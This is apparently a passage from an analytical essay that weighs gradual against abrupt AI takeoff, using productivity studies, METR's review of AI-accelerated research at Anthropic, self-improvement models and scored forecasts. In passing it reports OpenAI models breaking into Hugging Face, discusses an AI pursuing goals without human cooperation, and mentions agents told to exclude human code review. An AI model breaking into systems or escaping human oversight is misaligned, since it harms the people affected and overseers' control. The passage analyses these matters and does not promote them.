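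AI may not have caused all of that increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months. Their preferred estimate, from this comparison, is a gain of 1.46 times. Two alternative methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use, but its true size remains uncertain.

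The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed about the same. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though it wouldn't reveal code that is merely hard to maintain.

The gain also arrived gradually. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice. The study covers the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered a step change, but the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of either one. When they tested a fictitious model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. If a firm's employees learn at different speeds, a sudden improvement in AI can lead to a smooth rise in output, with no jump in the economic data.

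AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain may be due to chance. Much of the world's important software is old, so other companies could easily gain less.

Spending rose much faster than output. The company's bill for its main AI tool went from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, a twentyfold increase, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Existing customers are using far more AI, which helps explain how AI revenue can grow several times a year while the share of businesses using AI grows by half. The gap between spending and output also shows why revenue can grow faster than the amount of work customers get done.

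### From code to finished software

Pull requests are an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured later stages of software production, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, to reduce the effect of hidden AI use in the comparison group.

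The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools. The first completed lines of code as a developer typed, the second edited files under supervision, and the third worked on whole assignments without supervision.

| Measure of output | Output with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
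| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Headlines about the study usually cite the 180% increase in commits, but the increase shrinks to 30% by the time the work reaches users. The researchers also found more new apps in most of the four large app stores they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of them. The extra apps may be worse, or people may take time to find them.

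These results don't cover software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry. Even so, data from another source show a similar loss. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from the software company Faros AI, which followed more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and their review times rose 91%.

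#### How a bottleneck limits the gain

Before a software change reaches users, somebody has to decide what to build, check the code, combine it with other people's work and take responsibility for releasing it. If AI speeds up only writing the code, work piles up at the next stage. At the company studied by He and colleagues, pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so the number per reviewer doubled.

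Demirer and colleagues express this with an *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra code is worthless without extra human work. At 1 or above, unlimited code could eventually make up for a fixed amount of human work. Their estimate is 0.25, much closer to zero. In their model, if AI multiplies the amount of code by *A* and human work stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of:

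gain = [*θA*⁻³ + (1 − *θ*)]^(−1/3)

Here *θ* measures how much the stage depends on code to begin with. If *θ* is 0.5, the first 1% of extra code raises output by 0.5%. Two illustrative values give:

| Increase in code | Gain if *θ* = 0.5 | Gain if *θ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 times | 1.68 times |
| 10 times | 1.26 times | 2.15 times |
| Unlimited | 1.26 times | 2.15 times |

Once AI writes ten times as much code, making it better at writing code barely increases output. But this limit exists only while people do the next stage at their old speed. If AI doubled the capacity of both stages, output would double, and if it took over both completely, the limit would disappear. As with AI research, gains held back by a bottleneck could rise sharply once AI removes it.

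Companies are already relying less on human code review. In the study by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before but approved about twice as many without comment. As the number of pull requests grew, the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a company, StrongDM, that instructs its AI agents that humans must not review code. Other developers insist that a person should always make the final decision.

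The bottleneck is partly technical and partly depends on what people will tolerate. At one enthusiastic company, it eased over about a year, gradually enough for everyone to notice, which is roughly what Christiano would expect. A company that removed its last human reviewers in a single day could see a much more sudden change.

### Drugs, cars and data centres

Medicine fits Yudkowsky's account better than software does. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026) announced the start of the drug's Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would grow more than 300-fold in three years, but the trial would not finish any sooner.

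However, much of that wait comes from testing rather than bureaucracy, since doctors have to give the drug to patients and see what happens to their lungs over many months. Yudkowsky attributes the delay between invention and use mostly to the need for permission, but some of it is the time people need to learn how the physical world behaves. An AI that ignored regulators would still face that delay unless it could predict the results without running the experiments. This slightly weakens the argument from friction to an abrupt takeoff, because some of the obstacles that slow useful products could also slow an AI trying to develop new physical technology in secret.

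Permission to operate self-driving cars has varied from place to place. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but California didn't let it charge for such rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. Two months later, the state suspended Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Yudkowsky was right that a working car can wait years for approval. But Waymo could operate in Phoenix without waiting for approval in San Francisco, which illustrates Christiano's argument about willing jurisdictions on a small scale.

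In 2021 Christiano also expected self-driving cars to be widespread before AI became dangerous. He thought it would matter whether developers could add improvements to cars already on the road. If regulators approve a type of car and then allow software updates, the first version takes years to reach customers, but later ones might take days. Deployment would then speed up as AI improves, which is what Christiano predicted. If every important update needs a new approval, each one would face the delay Yudkowsky described.

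Christiano listed data centres among the things the world could easily build more of, but they now face much the same local resistance as housing. According to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026), American towns and counties voted on 41 measures about data centres on 3 November, and the industry lost nearly all of them. So far, construction has continued, and AI investment was helping to lift US growth in the months before the vote. Developers can often move to another town, but if resistance spreads faster than they can find new sites, AI will meet Yudkowsky's kind of friction in the one industry where its effect on growth is already clear.

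### Who else expected slow growth

The economic record since 2022 looks more like Yudkowsky's forecast than Christiano's, but Yudkowsky wasn't alone in expecting it. Economists have long known that important technologies take time to raise productivity. In 1987 Robert Solow pointed out that computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He and colleagues note that large investments in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s paid off only where firms also reorganized their work and taught people new skills.

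The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their view of AI on this history in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and they expect adoption to take decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could eventually be as important as electricity, but they expect people to stay in control of it and don't expect an abrupt takeoff.

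Ordinary growth can't distinguish Yudkowsky's view from the normal-technology view. Christiano once gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world economy sustained growth of 7% a year. AI has now proved it, with growth near 3%. Suppose, as a guess, that the chance of this order of events was two in three under both Yudkowsky's view and the normal-technology view. Someone who started with equal confidence in all three views should then have 20% in Christiano's and 40% in each of the others. This is one bit of evidence against gradualism relative to either alternative, and it doesn't favor an abrupt takeoff over no takeoff.

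The ten-month doubling at He and colleagues' company is weak evidence against the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because the firm was very well placed to benefit and the gain in older code was very small. But unlike electric motors, which could not redesign factories, AI can help people adopt it, for example by reviewing the code it writes. Comparisons with earlier technologies may therefore overstate how long friction will last.

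Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Yudkowsky about whether friction would still slow a much more capable system. A drug company waits for approval because it wants to sell its drug legally, but the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July needed no one's approval. If an AI can achieve its goals without customers, licences or cooperation from the people it affects, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy offers little protection.

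AI companies also face little friction when they use their own models. A company that uses its model to design the next one doesn't have to persuade a regulator, wait for a customer to reorganize or win a local vote, unless it needs another data centre. Human review and a shortage of computing power can still slow it down, but if those limits eased, the faster progress would barely show up in national statistics.

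## How far AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from inside AI companies. The most detailed is the METR study of Anthropic, the source of the estimate mentioned earlier that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

In 2021 Christiano imagined AI first doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again after about six months, and again after three. On the way to the first doubling, research should pass through intermediate speedups, such as 10%, 30% and 60%, over many months. On the abrupt view, AI's help might stay modest until it crossed a threshold, as in the reactor analogy, and then grow very quickly. The two paths can look identical before the threshold. To tell them apart, you need to know how much each gain in AI speeds up later gains, as well as how fast research is going today.

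### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The scores included those of unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

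METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most, but not all, of the METR team reached it.

The published part of the case relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

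| Estimate | Rate since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making nearly two years' worth of progress in one. But the 95% interval covers only errors in the models' scores. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Because of this y-axis problem, the estimate ranges from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the earlier rate, depending on the assumption.

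METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first explanation resembles what happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which looked like a leap for Anthropic but close to ordinary progress for the field, so some of Anthropic's acceleration may have been catching up with its rivals.

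Unreleased models are evidence that the speedup wasn't all catching up. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can see a single step at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The newer internal models make a lasting trend break more plausible than a one-off jump. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. People inside Anthropic were therefore best placed to notice the break.

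### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a large role in late 2025.

If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would now be 1.2. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). So AI's own effect can be less than a doubling even if METR's headline figure is right.

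Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80% figure is too high. Anthropic uses compute to test research ideas as well as to train its main models, and it would have a strong incentive to give faster researchers more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

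software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. A speed-up that depends this much on compute is also more vulnerable to a compute shortage.

### Redactions and what METR expects next

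Outsiders can't settle this argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's judgement that progress has doubled depends partly on evidence that readers can't see.

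Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also concluded that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers told METR that such contributions might come soon and that they had seen early signs of them.

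### Anthropic's own estimate

Anthropic had published a slightly lower estimate in August, writing in its public risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

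The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of research must be a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thinks it already has.

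The company's estimates rose over the year:

| Date | Who made the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Anthropic | "Well short of" a doubling |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Significant, but less than a doubling |
| Late September 2026 | Anthropic | At least 1.5 times |
| October 2026 | METR | About 2 times |

These estimates used different methods, so they don't form a reliable curve. METR's figure also reflects causes other than AI. Even so, several estimates fall between negligible help and full automation, which is roughly what a gradualist would expect.

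Anthropic's earlier evidence was weak. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and objected that a staff survey was small and its questions too coarse. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that by August, the company's best task-based tests had become too easy to measure further progress.

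### From eight times the code to faster research

According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by 2026, up from less than 5% before the preview of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

Code is only part of research. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on it and that AI doesn't help with anything else. In a standard economic model, this gives:

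researcher speed-up = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

A speed-up of 2.8 means that AI is as useful as having researchers do everything, including thinking and meetings, 2.8 times as fast.

That model sets the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work at 1. Kwa shows that the answer barely depends on this. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend the time they save on the other work, so coding must have become enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much. If it is a good substitute, they will spend most of their day coding, so a smaller gain per hour is enough. Working through Kwa's model with an eightfold increase in code gives:

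| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The last column is impressively stable, but this depends on researchers dividing their time well and on a line of new code being worth as much as a line of old code. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software production, which makes the second assumption look doubtful. If that elasticity applied to Anthropic's researchers, Kwa's model would imply that they code about 270 times as fast and spend only 1.5% of their time coding. That is hard to believe, so either code and other work are easier to substitute for each other at Anthropic, or many of the extra lines have little value.

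Kwa considers the problem of low-value code. In an early METR experiment, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per finished change when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle estimate of 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much useful code, which implies a researcher speed-up of 2.1. Nate Rush, also at METR, suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines as necessary and that about half of the code might have very little value. That gives about 2.7 times as much useful code and a speed-up of 1.6. Kwa's central estimate of the speed-up is 2.5.

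Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, so under Greenblatt's formula, a 2.5-fold gain in labour with no extra compute makes software progress only 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the effect implied by METR's 80% guess, but the agreement isn't strong confirmation. Kwa's figure is for the second quarter, METR's is for October, and both are very uncertain.

Code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. This is a steep rise, but AI went through clear intermediate stages.

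#### How much faster are the researchers?

In informal October polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

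METR tried to repeat that experiment with newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, think this probably makes their new estimate too low. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. This rise is also gradual, but the figures are all self-reported.

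Cotra nevertheless arrives at a number close to the one in the polls. The argument works backwards from METR's doubling:

1. AI improves through more training compute and through better methods. If each supplied half of the old progress and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better methods require researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute doesn't speed up, researchers must become 3² = 9 times as productive.
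3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold speed-up.

The result depends heavily on the first number. If Anthropic's true acceleration is 1.4, the figure METR gets with all developers included, then by the same steps methods would have to improve 1.8 times as fast and researchers would have to be only 3.2 times as productive. If Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute, as Tadepalli expects, they would need a smaller boost. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that even a fourfold speed-up was very unlikely. Better models have come out since then, but the estimates still range from about 2 to 12, and nobody outside Anthropic has the data to narrow that range much.

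### When feedback sustains itself

AI could double the speed of research without starting an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when progress would keep accelerating without more people or compute, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration.

Their model tracks the efficiency of AI methods. If efficiency doubles, training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute. The condition uses three elasticities, each of which measures the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

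*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

- *a* is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the amount of new improvement per month. It is usually well below 1, because ideas become harder to find.
- *b* is the effect of more capable AI on the amount of new improvement per month.
- *c* is the effect of higher efficiency on AI capability.

The threshold is 1 because the percentage growth rate rises only if a 1% gain in efficiency increases monthly improvement by more than 1%.

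Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so progress slows down unless people add more labour or compute. If AI becomes more useful for research and *b* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and the acceleration sustains itself.

Crossing the threshold need not be dramatic. When efficiency doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(total − 1):

| Total feedback | Growth rate after one doubling of efficiency | After five doublings |
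|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.87 times | 0.5 times |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 1.07 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.5 | 1.4 times | 5.7 times |

With a total of 1.1, the first doubling speeds up growth by only 7%, far too little for METR's methods to detect. A company with a total of 0.8 could be improving its models twice as fast as last year because it had hired people, bought compute and started using AI in work that people used to do alone. Christiano's ever-shorter doublings can continue without more people or compute only if the total is above 1, but research speed could double once whether the total is above or below 1.

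The total can also fall again. A shortage of data, compute or human judgement could reduce *b*, and an acceleration that had sustained itself for a while would then fade.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI research is to the point where its acceleration sustains itself. In their model, that happens if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. If ECI rises 15 points a year, 9% per point compounds to a 3.6-fold annual gain in research productivity, and 15% compounds to an eightfold gain. They concluded that AI research probably hadn't reached the threshold but was moving towards it.

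That conclusion is weaker than the precise figures suggest. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a note also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They consider *b*, the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress, the most uncertain link. They discuss several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration early, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

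METR's doubling doesn't provide the missing number, the strength of the feedback, because Anthropic's staff and compute weren't held fixed while its models improved. The paper asks companies to publish the growth rate of their algorithmic efficiency, how they divide research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the growth rate of its algorithmic efficiency, so the public can't apply the formula to the company with the best-documented acceleration.

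### What a doubling is worth as evidence

Christiano's theory predicts a measurable intermediate speed-up. Suppose his view gave a 90% chance that AI would roughly double research speed at a leading company well before it could do the research alone, and Yudkowsky's gave 60%. Observing that doubling would then favour Christiano's view by 1.5 to 1, or about 0.6 bits. These probabilities are guesses, and METR's uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration makes the evidence a little weaker.

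The finding is harder to reconcile with the shortest warning Yudkowsky considered, in which a mediocre self-improving AI might come only a month or an hour before a great one. AI has been giving Anthropic substantial help for longer than that. He could answer that the mediocre self-improver hasn't arrived yet, since people still choose the research directions and AI still can't do the most important training work alone. METR hasn't published anything that refutes this.

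Christiano's schedule can be tested over the next year. If Anthropic reached a doubling in October 2026 and followed his example, its research would be four times as fast as before by about April 2027 and eight times as fast by July. He was describing the whole field, and METR's figure is lower when it includes all developers, which suggests that the field may be behind Anthropic. But even the first step, from two to four times as fast, would take Anthropic beyond the threefold rate at the top of METR's current range, so a repeat of the assessment should be able to detect it.

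## Recorded predictions, the one resolved bet and later verdicts

Yudkowsky won his only resolved bet with Christiano, which was about whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

### The Olympiad bet

The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students solve six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In the comments under the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if AI won gold in 2024. Christiano put the probability at about 1% for 2024 and less than 4% by the end of 2025. Someone pointed out that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 8% for 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky doubled the 8% and said his own probability was at least 16%.

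Christiano, a former contestant, then went through ten past papers and imagined how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do on them. Gold usually requires solving five problems, but in some years four are enough. He thought the program might manage two of the papers, judged four tough but possible, and thought success on the other four was unlikely. Since developers could try every year and needed only one easy paper, he raised his estimate to 8%.

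He kept his estimate at 4% for a harder feat, solving the hardest problem on any paper from 2022 to 2025. He defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, with two exceptions. He would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging things). He expected computers to grind through some algebra and geometry problems that people find very hard.

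In early 2022 Christiano wrote down the final terms. An AI built before the contest had to be able to win gold under the contestants' time limits in at least one of the four years. They staked credibility rather than money.

The Google DeepMind and OpenAI systems that reached gold standard in July 2025 each solved the first five problems. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) counts the DeepMind result as a hit. Christiano borrowed terms from the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition that asked for an open-source program and proofs that a computer could check. The 2025 systems were private and wrote ordinary proofs for people to mark. But he and Yudkowsky had already said they didn't care about open source, and Yudkowsky had asked only that the technical capability exist by the end of 2025. The format of the proofs remains unresolved, but this is a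 minor issue because human contestants write ordinary proofs too.

None of the systems solved problem 6, a combinatorics puzzle about placing rectangular tiles on a 2025-by-2025 grid, so Christiano was right about the hardest problem in 2025. His forecast came closer to failing in 2024, when DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. That problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so his rule picked problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. AlphaProof also took far longer than the contest allows. If his rule had picked problem 6, his forecast would have been right only because of the time limit.

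That feat soon seemed plausible. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions for that year, one of which gave AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad.

#### What the win was worth

Yudkowsky gave the result a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, or one bit of evidence. If no AI had reached gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.1 in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit.

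This lopsided scoring is fair. An observer who trusted both men equally would have given gold a 12% chance. If each man starts with 1,000 points of credibility, gold moves 333 points to Yudkowsky, and no gold would have moved 45 to Christiano. For the observer, the expected transfer was therefore about 40 points in each direction (12% of 333 and 88% of 45).

Christiano's decision to look up the old papers saved him a bit. At his earlier figure of 4%, he would have lost by two.

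In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the result a 2.3% chance and specialists gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A play-money market created for the bet stood at 58% until one trader pushed it down to 40%.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Bits gained or lost relative to Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | −1.8 |
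| Christiano | 8% | 0 |
| Specialists | 8.6% | +0.1 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | +1.0 |
| Play-money market, after that trade | 40% | +2.3 |

Christiano's forecast was about as far off as the specialists'. Yudkowsky's was more accurate, but the market's was better still, by a wider margin, and its traders didn't need a theory of takeoff to make it. In 2022, one commenter thought most people working in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky and give a probability above 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy about the bet.

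Another commenter objected that one bit was far too much because neither man had studied the question carefully, and suggested raising Yudkowsky's weight by about 5% instead of doubling it. Christiano largely agreed and said it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

#### Speed or abruptness?

The bet mostly tested how fast AI would improve at mathematics. Christiano based his low probability on how hard he thought the problems were for machines, and said it was too early to extrapolate a trend. Theorem proving had attracted little money, so his theory was compatible with rapid gains once somebody spent more, as Yudkowsky noticed at the time.

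Progress to gold also looks fairly gradual. Christiano had given "bronze or silver" a probability of perhaps 20%, and imagined a developer winning a lesser medal one year and gold the next. DeepMind did almost exactly this, reaching silver-medal standard in 2024 and gold in 2025.

Christiano also made a side forecast that tested their disagreement about abruptness better than the main bet did. He gave only a 20% chance that an AI that won gold would solve all six problems. He guessed that Yudkowsky might say 50% or more, because Yudkowsky expected AI to pass quickly through the human range. The AIs that won gold solved five. If Yudkowsky's number was 50%, this result favours Christiano by a factor of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, or about 0.7 bits, which offsets most of what he lost on the main bet. Yudkowsky never confirmed the number, so the result doesn't belong in the official score.

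### Nvidia and self-driving cars

In the same 2021 conversation, Christiano said that Nvidia sold its AI chips for about ten times what they cost to make, and predicted that it couldn't keep this up. He expected competitors to reduce the markup, computing to get cheaper, and Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He was happy to use TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, as the comparison. He also said that he had made the same investment the previous year and lost, because his semiconductor shares rose 50% while Nvidia's rose 70%.

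Christiano lost again, by a much wider margin. Nvidia's shares rose roughly eightfold between that conversation and the end of 2025, while TSMC's rose about two and a half times. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, went from about 65% in the year to January 2022 to 75% three years later, so its average selling price rose from 2.9 times production cost to 4 times. Christiano gave no deadline, so his prediction could still come true if the markup collapses, but it was badly wrong for at least four years.

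Yudkowsky made no rival forecast, so he gets no credit. The miss still matters a little for takeoff because, under Christiano's theory, rivals quickly close the gap when a lot of money is at stake. Yudkowsky remarked in 2021 that Nvidia's markup already sounded like a "pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs". One company can evidently stay ahead for years in an enormous market. That makes it easier to imagine an AI developer doing the same, though Nvidia built its lead through steady improvement rather than a sudden leap.

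Around the same time, Yudkowsky wrote that he would "very tentatively guess" that AI would kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialized. If driverless taxis count as commercialized self-driving cars, the guess was wrong when he made it, since Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix. A commenter assumed he meant a car that could drive itself anywhere, and proposed a test in which a publicly available car crosses the United States on its own. Waymo's taxis keep to mapped areas, so they don't meet that test.

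Yudkowsky replied that he had no strong view. He said Christiano was sure that people would be able to buy a self-driving car, and that when this happened, he himself would learn little from it about how much time was left. A tentative guess with no number or definition provides almost no evidence, whether it turns out right or wrong.

### Bets that cannot pay the winner

The predictions most central to the dispute are about growth, and none of them has resolved. Besides the four-year doubling test and the single year of 10% growth, Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, provided both men agreed automation was the cause. Four years at exactly 10% would raise output by 46%, short of a doubling, so this is an easier test than his definition of slow takeoff. The IMF forecasts 3.4% growth for 2027, so the four-year run is very unlikely to start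 before 2028 or finish before the end of 2031.

Christiano immediately saw the problem with all such bets and told Yudkowsky, "you don't get to win until doom". If Yudkowsky is 80% sure that the world will end without a boom and stakes $100 at even odds, he has a 20% chance of losing $100 and an 80% chance of winning money he won't live to spend. His expected loss is $20. Better odds don't help, because he couldn't spend a larger prize either.

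Bets on human extinction usually pay the pessimist first, because no one could collect afterward. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't wiped out humanity by the start of 2030. Leaving interest aside, these terms favor anyone who thinks the chance of survival is below one half. But the bet depends only on whether and when AI wipes out humanity, so a gradual takeoff that killed everyone in 2029 would cancel Yudkowsky's debt just as an abrupt one would.

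Christiano suggested declaring Yudkowsky the winner slightly early, for example if growth hit 50% in one year after staying below 10% the year before. This rule would cover a sudden boom, but Yudkowsky's main scenario has no boom. They also discussed giving Yudkowsky credit six months before the end. Christiano thought the situation would probably be clear by then without any bet, but Yudkowsky doubted that other people would notice.

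The record of resolved growth bets will therefore be biased toward Christiano. People would be around to see him win if there were a boom, but nobody would be left to score the bet after the abrupt ending Yudkowsky predicts. So the fact that Yudkowsky hasn't won such a bet yet is not evidence against him.

### Too slow is a different error from too smooth

Many more people have made dated forecasts about AI in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored about 18 months of them, including his own:

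| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Task length that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
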